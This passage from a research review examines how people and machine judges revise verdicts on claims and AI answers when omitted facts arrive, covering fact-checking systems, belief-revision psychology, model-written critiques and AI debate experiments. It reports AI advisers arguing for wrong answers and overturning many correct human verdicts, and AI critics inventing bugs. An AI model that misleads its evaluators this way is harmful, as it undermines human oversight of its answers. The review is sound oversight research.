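GPT-4o-mini inferred the intents from the rulings and then filtered them for quality. Two people reviewed a sample of 100, and their agreement with the model ranged from 92% to 99% across four criteria. These percentages cover only the intents that the model had approved, so they don't show how many good ones it threw out. The journalists who wrote the rulings already knew what each claim had left out, and an ordinary reader might take a different message from the claim.

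Tang and colleagues then built TRACER, a system that gives claims a second assessment after an ordinary automated fact-checker has judged them. It works as follows:

1. A model sorts the evidence into presented and hidden.
2. A language model infers the claim's intent.
3. The language model lists assumptions that must hold for the intended conclusion to be true. It supposes that each one is false and asks whether the conclusion becomes less likely. If so, the system looks for hidden evidence that supports or contradicts the assumption.
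4. The language model reconsiders the verdict in light of that evidence. If there is none, the original verdict stands.

An existing fact-checker called HiSS rated the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher" as true because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the claim was meant to blame Obama's policies. It found that the claim left out evidence that electricity rates had risen considerably faster under George W. Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

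On 2,000 claims from 2020 to 2025, TRACER raised HiSS's accuracy from 78.3% to 81.9%. The combined system recognised 66.8% of the 406 half-true claims, up from 37.9% for HiSS alone, which is about 117 more claims. Of the claims it labelled half-true, 55.3% really were, up slightly from 53.7%. But because it used the label more often, it also wrongly labelled about 86 more claims half-true.

The step that tests assumptions is meant to limit such mistakes. Without it, the system did slightly better on half-truths but worse across the three categories overall, because it treated too many omissions as important. A person looking for faults in an AI answer could easily make the same mistake.

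These results don't give a flip rate, because Tang and colleagues report how well the final labels match PolitiFact's but not how many claims went from true to half-true. Even that change is a flip only for someone who would reject a half-true claim. The number of half-truths a detector finds also depends on the mix of claims. About 38% of the claims in the training set were half-true, compared with 20% in the newer test set. Public debate may have changed, or PolitiFact may have chosen different claims to check.

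### True facts that mislead machines

TRACER adds facts that improve a verdict. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of facts that are true but misleading. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English, each with such a fact as a hint. One question asks which country the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. The answer is Switzerland, but the hint is that he married a German student in 1931, with no mention that this was his second marriage.

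Nine language models answered about 48% of the English questions correctly without help and about 23% with the hint. The share of answers matching the hint rose from 23% to 67%. When the models were instead given an explanation containing the relevant fact, such as the nationality of Jamalzadeh's first wife, they answered 97% of the questions correctly.

Shafiei and colleagues also counted how often a model changed its answer after receiving the hint. Models changed their answers on about 38% of the questions where they had labeled the hint true in a separate test, and on about 50% of those where they had been uncertain about it. Perhaps they changed more often when uncertain because they had less information about those topics and so less basis for keeping their first answer.

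This is close to a flip rate for machines, but a change among four options is not always a reversal. The models had to reply with just a number, and they included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer systems have long since overtaken. The result still matters for how researchers choose facts, because a true and apparently relevant fact can produce many harmful flips if it is itself missing context.

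A machine judge may also act on the facts for only one side when it has facts for both. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave machine judges 150 real-world claims that a public dataset labels as having conflicting evidence, along with the evidence the dataset's annotators had collected. The judges could call each claim supported, refuted, short of evidence, or subject to conflicting evidence. Four judges answered "supported" or "refuted" for between 21% and 48% of the claims. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three earlier models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

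The instructions had included a detailed description of the "conflicting" label, three examples of its use, and a direction to the judges not to reduce such cases to one side. When Xu only named the four labels, the share of one-sided verdicts rose to between 59% and 64%.

Xu then asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the same evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. For claims they had correctly judged one-sided, these two models reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The test did not work reliably for the other two judges. So at least two of the models could often identify the counter-evidence when asked directly, even though their verdicts had not reflected it. Xu had switched off or minimised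 the models' reasoning, which may have made these errors more common.

The dataset's "conflicting" labels are also open to dispute, since nobody has independently confirmed them and some people would call "refuted" a fair verdict on the face mask claim because the exception applies to few people. But if the judges' behaviour is typical, an experiment that estimated flips with machine judges could miss many omitted facts that the same judges identify as important.

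### Misleading posts with and without a note

Experiments on social media notes come closer to human evaluators, because people see the same post with or without the missing context. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts from X (formerly Twitter), half of them misleading. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw only the posts. The second saw a flag on each misleading post saying that expert fact-checkers had found it misleading, and the third saw a similar flag attributed to other users. The fourth saw a community note, a short text by X users that explains why the post is misleading. All the notes were real ones that people with differing viewpoints had rated helpful.

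Participants rated how misleading each post was on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to 0 to 100. Misleading posts averaged 73 without a fact-check. Notes raised this by 9.6 points, expert flags by 7.1 and user flags by 6.0. Notes had a larger effect on supporters of Joe Biden (11.0 points) than on supporters of Donald Trump (8.1).

An increase of 9.6 points is a little more than half a step on the original seven-point scale, and very different flip rates could produce it. The average would have risen by about this much if roughly one participant in ten had moved from the lowest rating to the highest and nobody else had moved. The same is true if 29% had moved just across the middle, from 3 to 5, or if everyone who changed had already considered the post misleading and became more certain. Greater certainty can't explain every individual case, but it probably explains some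 of the increase, since most people in the first group already recognised the misleading posts. Each participant saw a post in only one form, so the study can't show who would have changed their mind.

A flag contains no new fact about the post's subject, yet expert flags had about three-quarters of the effect of notes. Part of a note's effect may therefore come from learning that someone has objected. To separate this from the effect of the explanation, Drolsbach and colleagues ran a second experiment with 675 people, in which some of the notes also carried a user flag. Combining the two experiments, they estimate that adding an explanation to a user flag raised ratings by another 5.5 points.

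The fact-checks also affected ratings of posts without them. Participants who saw notes on the misleading posts rated the other posts 3.2 points less misleading than the first group did, and flags had a larger effect, about 5 points. People apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that a post was sound. Similarly, an evaluator who learns about omissions in some AI answers could judge the rest more leniently.

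Changing one's judgment of a post is different from deciding not to share it. Someone might believe a post but not share it for fear of embarrassment, or share a post they doubt because it is funny. Drolsbach and colleagues also asked participants whether they would share the posts, but put those results in a supplement because rating the posts first could have influenced the answers. Even if a note reduced sharing, the drop would not show how many people had changed their verdict.

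### From claims to AI answers

The idea of an implied conclusion applies well to AI answers, because the user's question often makes the conclusion clear. If someone with a sore knee asks about ibuprofen, an answer that gives a dose implies that they can safely take it. That conclusion assumes they take no medicine that interacts with ibuprofen, so the warning about warfarin is critical, while the year ibuprofen went on sale is not. Researchers could use the same reasoning to decide which omitted facts to reveal, if they have a reliable source for them.

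The rates from SufficientFacts don't carry over to AI answers, because the evidence there was so sparse. In FEVER, 87% of claims rest on a single sentence. The remaining text repeated the missing information, making the deletion harmless, in only 83 of the 3,000 cases. AI answers are often longer and more repetitive, and evaluators can use what they already know, which the annotators were not allowed to do, so one missing fact is less likely to change a judgment.

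An AI answer may also contain many claims. Learning that electricity rates rose faster under Obama's predecessor changes the verdict on a one-sentence claim about utility bills. In a ten-paragraph answer about the economy, the same fact might discredit only one sentence. Whether the verdict on the whole answer flips depends on how central that sentence is to the question and how many flaws the evaluator will tolerate.

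People who evaluate AI answers may have less reason to resist a correction than readers of political posts, since party loyalty rarely affects views on something like an ibuprofen dose. But they could respond just as strongly to a hint that something is wrong. An experimenter who introduces the warfarin warning as "an important fact that the answer left out" is in effect flagging the answer as flawed. To measure the effect of the fact itself, the experiment would need a comparison group that gets the same introduction followed by a true but unimportant fact.

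## How people revise a judgment when the missing information arrives

Researchers can measure how often people reverse their own judgments only by asking the same person before and after revealing the missing information. The experiments on social media notes did not do this, but a few other studies have, though not with AI answers. Related experiments help explain why people revise too little or too much.

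### Reading the other side

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, came closest to measuring a flip rate. They told 1,261 Americans about a fictional school whose water supply was drying up, and asked whether the school board should merge it with another school or keep it separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Of the rest, 503 read only the neutral point and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral point and the arguments for staying separate.

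On average, people who had read one side rated their information as adequate as the controls rated theirs, and they considered themselves equally competent to decide. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the controls. Gehlbach and colleagues concede that this illusion of information adequacy may seem obvious, since these readers had no way of knowing that the article left anything out. But an evaluator reading an AI answer often has no way of knowing what it leaves out either.

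In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against.

Half of the one-sided readers then read a second article with the arguments they had missed, and chose again. Gehlbach and colleagues expected them to cling to their first opinion, and most kept it. Of those who had started with the arguments for merging, 64% kept their first choice and 36% switched to the only other option. Of those who had started with the arguments against, 68% kept theirs and 32% switched.

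These flips were enough to make both groups' judgments similar to those of the controls. If nearly all the people who switched moved towards the side they had just read about, support for merging fell from 88% to about 52% in one group and rose from 23% to about 55% in the other. Popular Science's *Why people insist they're correct without all the facts* gives the final split as about 55 to 45, much like that of the controls. So each group as a whole could have taken full account of the missing information even though only a third of people changed their minds.

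A third is probably too high an estimate for a single omitted fact. The second article added three arguments, all pointing the same way, on a question that divided fully informed people almost evenly. Some of the participants who switched might have chosen "cannot tell" if it had been an option. Everyone also read a new article before choosing a second time, so some may have switched even without it.

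The participants had also formed their opinions about a fictional school only minutes earlier. Popular Science notes that the result may not hold for entrenched beliefs. This may matter less for judgments of AI answers than for political opinions, because an evaluator's verdict on an AI answer is usually just as recent.

### Knowing that something is missing

One simple remedy could be to warn evaluators that an answer may be incomplete. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people make allowances when they know they have heard only one side. Students read about six legal disputes and estimated how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff in each. The jurors were other students who had read both sides' arguments and voted individually. Some of the estimators saw only one side's arguments, and the researchers reminded them at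 every case that the jurors had seen more.

Despite the reminders, students who read only the plaintiff's arguments expected an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's expected 9.5. Those who read both sides expected 11.3. Everyone also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. Students who read one side gave slightly narrower ranges (10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1), although their estimates were no more accurate and in some conditions less so. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to almost five votes.

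Everyone read a background summary that included all the facts used in the arguments. In one case, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a manager suddenly enforced a rule about where he could talk to employees. Someone who had read only the chain's arguments could easily have guessed that he would complain about the sudden change. An evaluator who has never heard of warfarin can't guess the missing warning, so allowing for an omitted fact should be even harder.

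A more specific prompt worked much better. In another experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half the students, before they estimated the vote, to rate how strong the other side's arguments were likely to be. This cut the gap between the two sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. The gap apparently came more from failing to think about the other side than from dismissing it.

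Such a prompt would probably also lower the flip rate by making evaluators stricter from the start. A low flip rate could then reflect careful first verdicts.

Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that people tend either to account fully for hidden information or to ignore it. Students in Bonn estimated an unknown number from their own clue and those of five computer players, some of which were hidden. The rules let students work out whether each hidden clue was above or below 100. In one round, a student's own clue was 130 and the other visible clues were 110, 90 and 70, for an average of 100. The two hidden clues had to be below 100, which made them 70 on average, and including them lowers the overall average to 90. The median answer was 100 among students who had to infer the hidden clues and 90 in a control group that was shown the 70s.

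About 40% of the students who had to make the inference accounted almost fully for the hidden clues. Most of the rest ignored them completely, and few were in between. In a separate question, a large majority could calculate what a hidden clue was worth, so poor arithmetic was not the main problem. Drawing students' attention to the hidden players, without explaining what to do about them, led most to account fully for the hidden clues.

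Enke also showed students the answers of two others who had seen the same clues. Hardly anyone changed their answer, even when the others were right. A critique that identifies the gap may therefore persuade evaluators who would ignore simple disagreement. For misleading social media posts, however, a flag from expert fact-checkers without an explanation moved ratings almost as much as an explanation did. Perhaps people defer to experts but see no reason to trust another student over themselves.

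### How the given facts set the standard

Omission neglect is consumer researchers' term for failing to notice or allow for missing information about a product. It arises partly because people decide what matters based on what the description mentions.

In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) gave 171 students four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and paintwork, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the description away and asked which features matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they had not.

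The 18 students who knew a lot about bicycles listed 2.22 and 1.78 on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts may be less easily led by a description because they have their own standards. If so, a pharmacist would be more likely than a layperson to notice that advice on ibuprofen omits other medicines. But 18 people are too few to establish this.

In another experiment, business students read about three good features of a car and then divided 100 percentage points of importance among a list of features, with an entry for "all other attributes". The three features got 80.8% of the total importance when the list had only those three, and 34.7% when it had nine. Students with the longer list also rated the car lower, at 0.31 instead of 1.65 on a scale from −4 to 4, although they had learned nothing new about it.

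People may lower their opinion of something just because they realise how much they don't know. An evaluator who sees a list of what advice on medicines should cover might reject the ibuprofen answer before learning about warfarin. A study that introduced the warfarin warning with such a list would count this as a flip caused by the omitted fact, even though the list caused it.

Readers may have a sensible reason for giving the stated facts so much weight. In ordinary conversation, people expect a helpful speaker to mention whatever is most relevant. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the experts could have made the same assumption but were less affected. The assumption is risky with AI answers because audits often found important omissions in them.

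Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) explain in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that consumers who notice missing information often fill it in by inference, which makes them feel more certain. For example, an evaluator might notice that the ibuprofen answer mentions no interactions and conclude that there are none worth mentioning. Learning about warfarin would then contradict a belief the evaluator had formed, not just fill a gap.

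### Too little revision and too much

When the missing fact arrives, people can revise their judgment too little or too much. Researchers usually measure both against Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. Revising less than the rule requires is called conservatism.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in a single experiment that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. They told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. Participants saw a single card and estimated the chance that it came from each deck. The researchers varied the strength of this clue by changing the mix of suits.

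The strength of a clue, S, is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the card is under one deck than the other. On average, participants reacted as if the strength were

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

If the correct answer after seeing the card was 90%, this formula gives about 83%. People overreacted to the weakest clues, treating the card as about twice as informative as it was. Earlier experiments had mostly used strong clues, which helps explain why underreaction was "by far the dominant direction of bias" in a 2019 survey that Augenblick and colleagues cite.

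Their explanation is that people usually know whether new information should raise or lower their judgment but are unsure by how much, so they treat it as moderately important. In the same way, basketball fans predicting the winner of a game reacted too strongly to a basket in the first quarter, when it is a weak predictor of the result, and too weakly to one in the fourth. An evaluator who learns about warfarin is in a similar position, since the fact clearly counts against the answer but it is hard to say by how much.

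The formula suggests that conservatism would prevent flips mainly among confident evaluators. If an evaluator is 90% sure that an answer is acceptable (odds of 9 to 1), then under Bayes' rule a new fact should reverse that judgment if it is more than 9 times as likely to come up with an unacceptable answer as with an acceptable one. For someone who follows the formula, it would have to be about 28 times as likely. For an evaluator who is only 60% sure, the threshold hardly changes, from 1.5 under Bayes' rule to about 1.4 under the formula. People with one-sided information tend to be overconfident, so they may be especially prone to missing flips. These numbers are rough because they are extrapolated from card games.

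The complexity of a problem also affects how people revise a judgment. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2023) argue in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* that people simplify a complex problem by focusing on the possibilities that the new information brings to mind. Their model predicts overreaction when the situation is complex or the information is unreliable, and underreaction when the situation is simple and the information precise. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2025) found in *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation* that complexity leads people to underreact even more when nothing in particular draws their attention.

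Whether people underreact or overreact to new information also depends on the task. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that people mostly underreact when they infer which of several possibilities is true, as with the cards, but mostly overreact in surveys that ask for economic and financial forecasts. Deciding whether an AI answer is acceptable looks more like inference. But an experimenter who presents one omitted fact by itself draws attention to it, which could push evaluators towards overreaction.

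Wright, Clarkson and Kardes (2015) tested for this kind of overreaction in *The Effects of Omitting-Then-Revealing Product Attribute Information*. In their first experiment, 220 people evaluated a holiday package. Some saw all the information at once, while others learned some of it only after an initial evaluation. Everyone then reported how much their intention to buy had changed. Good news raised intentions more when it came late, and bad news lowered them more. The test statistics imply large differences of roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

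Wright and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that people give too much weight to a fact that is first omitted and then revealed, because people who had seen everything from the start had no new reason to change their intentions. Overreaction would mean that people who learned the fact late ended up with a more extreme opinion of the holiday than people who knew it from the start. The effect also disappeared among people who scored high on a test of resistance to change, so the same revelation might flip some evaluators' judgments but not others'.

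People also revise too little because of continued influence, the tendency to keep relying on information after learning that it is wrong. This matters less for most omitted facts, because they add to an answer without making any of it false. For example, ibuprofen still relieves pain after the evaluator learns about warfarin. Continued influence matters more when the omitted fact discredits the answer's source. An evaluator who learns that the dose came from another drug's leaflet might still remember it as roughly right.

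### Revised, or revised enough

A flip rate alone can't distinguish people who revise too little from people who had little reason to revise. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, solved this problem in a randomised trial with 108 computer scientists, most of them doctoral students. The trial tested for anchoring, the tendency to start from an initial number and adjust it too little. Authors at scientific conferences often suspect anchoring when reviewers barely change their scores after reading the authors' replies.

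Each participant reviewed the same fake paper about a tool for detecting untrustworthy products on shopping websites, whose main result appeared in an animated chart. Half the participants saw the working animation, which showed an improvement of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. For the others, it was stuck on the first frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02. After they submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them edit their scores.

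The study used a fault for which the authors were not to blame, because reviewers who learn that authors have corrected their own mistake may still mark them down for making it, which would look like anchoring. Participants also believed that the study was about new media in scientific papers, so they had no reason to try to appear open-minded.

The trial compares people who got the full evidence late with people who had it from the start. Because chance decided who was in which group, the early group's scores show roughly what the late group would have given if the chart had worked all along. The share of the necessary revision that people made is then

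share of gap closed = (revised score − initial score) / (early group's score − initial score)

A value of 1 means that people who learned the fact late reached the same judgment they would have made if they had known it from the start. A lower value means they revised too little, and a higher value means they revised too much.

| Average score | Initial, faulty chart | Revised, working chart | Early group | Share of gap closed |
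|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 | 75% |
| Quality of the evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 | 108% |

Only 15 of the 54 late reviewers (28%) changed their overall score, nine of them by one point and six by two. These changes were still enough to close about three-quarters of the gap with the early group, because the better chart raised the overall score by only half a point on average. Twenty-two late reviewers changed the score that the chart affected most directly, which closed the gap on that score completely.

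Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring, but the trial could easily have missed it. Reviewers disagreed more than the researchers had expected, so the margin of error on a difference in overall scores between two groups of 54 is nearly 0.6 points, slightly more than the entire initial gap. The overall scores are therefore compatible with substantial anchoring or with none. The 13 late reviewers who had little confidence in their reviews ended at 5.62, compared with 6.15 for similar reviewers in the early group. This hints at anchoring, but the comparison is too small and exploratory to rely on.

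The experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues has the same structure, with controls who read both sides from the start. It had many more participants, and by the same measure, those who read the second side later closed roughly the whole gap. The two studies suggest that people can revise a judgment about as far as they should when they have just made it and have no stake in it. Both studies compared groups, though, so some individuals could have revised too little and others too much.

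The same comparison would work for AI answers. Suppose 80 of 100 evaluators accept the ibuprofen answer without the warning about warfarin, and only 50 of another 100 accept it when they know about the interaction beforehand. If acceptance in the first group falls to 65 after they learn the fact, they have made half the revision needed to match the second group. Without the second group, a researcher would see a net change of 15 verdicts but couldn't tell whether it was too small or too large. The second group may also misjudge how much the fact matters, so the comparison shows only whether learning it late makes a difference.

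Evaluators might find it harder to revise their judgments than Liu's reviewers did. The reviewers could blame their first score on the faulty chart, whereas an evaluator who approved an answer without an important warning may feel that they should have known better. Reviewers at real conferences could also defend their first opinion to protect their reputations among colleagues. Liu's reviewers had to raise their scores, but learning an omitted fact about an AI answer will usually lead an evaluator to lower theirs.

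At real conferences, scores change even less often than in the trial. Liu and colleagues report that 9.8% of reviews at NeurIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference, changed in score after the authors replied. At ACL 2018, a language technology conference, 13% of scores changed, and the changes probably affected the acceptance of 6.6% of papers. In a separate experiment on peer review, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from other, fictitious reviewers. Scores may rarely change after authors reply because reviewers are reluctant to listen to them, but many replies probably contain nothing that should change a score, and at NeurIPS reviewers joined the discussion for only about a third of the reviews. The conference figures can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows what scores the reviewers would have given if the paper had included the authors' replies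 from the start.

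## Experiments that gave evaluators of AI answers more information

Several research teams have given people extra information about an AI answer, or about a claim that AI systems were arguing over, and measured the effect on their verdicts. Most of these experiments compared people who had the information with others who did not, so they show how much the overall results shifted but not how many individuals would have changed their minds. The exceptions are experiments on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, because they recorded each person's verdict before and after the extra information.

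### Facts about the user

Malaviya and colleagues found that many questions to chatbots need more context for a good answer. They also tested whether context changes which answer people prefer. They supplied the context as follow-up questions with answers, for example that the person asking about coffee has hypertension. Three evaluators compared two models' answers to each of 100 questions, for three pairs of models under three conditions, which gave 2,700 ratings. In the first condition, evaluators saw no context. In the second, they saw the context, but the models had written their answers without it. In the third, evaluators saw the context and the models wrote new answers to fit it.

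The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model's answer won. The remaining questions were ties.

| Models compared | Evaluated by | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for evaluators and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Machine judges | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
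| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | Machine judges | 47.4 / 47.1 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | Machine judges | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |

Giving context only to the evaluators didn't change which model people preferred in any of the three pairs, but it changed the machine judges' preference in all three. One of those changes started from a near tie between Claude and Llama. People's preference changed in two pairs, but only when the models had also rewritten their answers. Those changes aren't flips, because the evaluators were judging different answers.

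A total can stay stable even when many verdicts flip. People's vote totals for GPT-4o and Gemini hardly changed, but that would also happen if a third of the verdicts had flipped, half of them in each direction. The machine judges' totals give a minimum for the share of verdicts that flipped. Gemma won 55% of the questions without context and 47% with it, and almost no ties remained, so at least about 8% of the verdicts must have flipped from Gemma to Jamba, assuming that both figures cover the same questions. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 7% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 2% for Claude and Llama. Two models can therefore trade places in a ranking even if very few verdicts flip.

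The human results are also imprecise. Malaviya and colleagues dropped questions on which the three evaluators reached no majority, leaving 80 to 93 in each comparison. Gemini initially led GPT-4o by only seven questions, a gap that chance could easily have produced. When human evaluators gained context, the largest change was a move towards ties. Between Claude and Llama, ties rose from 4% to 18%, and Claude's lead shrank from 21 points to 9. Some evaluators may have realised that neither answer suited the user, and might have rejected both if the experiment had allowed it.

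The context averaged about nine details per question, some about the length, format or tone the user wanted. Evaluators with context also had to check every detail against both answers before choosing, so they received a checklist as well as new facts. A longer list of features was enough to lower students' opinions of a car, and the checklist could have had a similar effect here.

Malaviya and colleagues suggest that machine judges reacted more strongly because they systematically check whether an answer meets explicit requirements. When people and machines explained their choices, context reduced the share of reasons based on surface features, such as style and length, by 5 to 7 percentage points. Evaluators can apparently start judging answers on better grounds without changing which answer they prefer.

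### Critiques written by a model

With a critique, evaluators don't have to think of the missing fact themselves. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI described an early test in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a model to criticise summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game.

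Evaluators had to list as many flaws in a summary as they could and rate it from 1 to 7. Those who could use up to eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, and the largest increase was in minor flaws. Evaluators without critiques found a flaw in 54% of the model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6, while those with critiques found a flaw in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

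The number of flips this implies depends on the cut-off for accepting a summary. If evaluators accept only summaries in which they find no flaw, the critiques raised the rejection rate by 24 percentage points. But a rating of 4.9 is still above the middle of the scale. If evaluators accept anything rated 4 or higher, most summaries that lost a point for a minor omission would still pass.

The extra flaws could also have been false. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The summary writers considered 71% of the assisted evaluators' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted evaluators, so the assistance produced more criticism of about the same quality. The writers still considered more than a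 quarter of the criticisms unfounded, so critiques can cause harmful flips too.

These models are now very old. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes critics that OpenAI later trained for computer code. The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code. This doesn't show how many of the original evaluators would have changed their ratings after seeing the critiques. The critics sometimes invented bugs. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

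Reading the same critique may pull evaluators' verdicts together. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small feasibility study in which four people rated a conference paper using one AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With a cut-off between 5 and 6, three of the original reviewers would accept the paper, but only one of the people with the critique would. Four ratings of a single paper can't show how common this is. But the narrow range would be expected if everyone had anchored on the critique, which the study describes as an unsolved problem for designers of AI critiques.

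The procedure in *Tampered ML* (2026) is close to one that could measure flips. Reviewers see two designs for a machine-learning experiment, one from a published paper and one with a planted flaw. They choose the design they think is sounder or answer "Unclear". They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential. If they also chose again, researchers could count how many switched from the flawed design to the published one.

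### Opposing arguments from AI systems

Researchers are interested in AI debate because it might let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Each side can bring up facts that the other left out. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people through an online panel, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They then went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI adviser, and judged the claim again. They could ask questions during the rounds, and the AI systems had scientific sources to cite.

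In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics from science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, either read three rounds of debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only supported research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. One debater mentioned that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had started commercial service in 1976. The other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. For a participant who had never heard of Concorde, its existence was an omitted fact that could settle the question if they believed the right debater.

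The table shows how often participants in the two studies flipped their judgments. The debate figures for Carro and colleagues combine three groups. Two of these groups discussed the question with others after giving the verdicts counted here.

| Study and format | Pairs of verdicts | All verdicts that flipped | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 26% | 45% | 15% |
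| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 448 | 37% | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 324 | 26% | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 80 | 43% | 41% | 44% |

In both studies, about a quarter of all verdicts flipped after a debate, although the topics, participants and AI models differed. A single adviser produced more flips, but most went from right to wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, participants corrected almost the same share of their wrong verdicts with an adviser as with a debate, but reversed twice as large a share of their right ones. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with an adviser.

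In the group Carro and colleagues treat as their main test of debate, which had 92 people, the share of correct verdicts rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Corrective flips (from wrong to right) made up 20.7% of verdicts, and harmful flips (from right to wrong) made up 4.3%. But in another group of 105 people who had also just read a debate, harmful flips made up 13.3% and nearly cancelled out the corrective ones. With groups of this size, a harmful flip rate from a single experiment is not very reliable.

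The adviser's position made the biggest difference. Rahman and colleagues' figures show that participants changed their verdict in 60% of the 223 sessions in which the adviser argued against it. They did so in 75% of these sessions when their first verdict was wrong and in 51% when it was right. Participants with mainstream views gave up 61% of their right verdicts when the adviser opposed them, compared with 39% for sceptics.

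Participants also flipped in 14% of the sessions in which the adviser had argued for their first verdict. Some may have found the arguments unconvincing, or asked a question that exposed a weakness. Others might have answered differently the second time anyway. Neither study had a group that judged twice without hearing arguments, so it isn't possible to tell from the tables which flips the arguments caused and which were spontaneous.

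An experimenter who reveals one omitted fact about an AI answer is in much the same position as the single adviser, because the evaluator hears a reason to reject the answer and nothing in its defence. If a wrong adviser can overturn half of all correct verdicts, a true but unimportant fact could also overturn many. A high flip rate would then be weak evidence that evaluators had needed the fact. Experimenters could address this by letting another person or a model defend the answer before the evaluator gives a second verdict.

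The rates in the table are probably higher than a single omitted fact would produce. Each debate in the study by Carro and colleagues contained six arguments of up to 100 words each, and the COVID-19 sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average. Participants also had no "cannot tell" option, and they judged single claims rather than whole AI answers.

Participants were less likely to correct a wrong verdict when they were confident in it, which fits the pattern in the card experiments. Rahman and colleagues found that debate corrected 62% of wrong verdicts when participants had been at most 40% confident, but only 33% when they had been at least 70% confident. People also became more confident after hearing from an adviser, whether or not the increase was justified. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a session with one adviser,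 while accuracy fell slightly.

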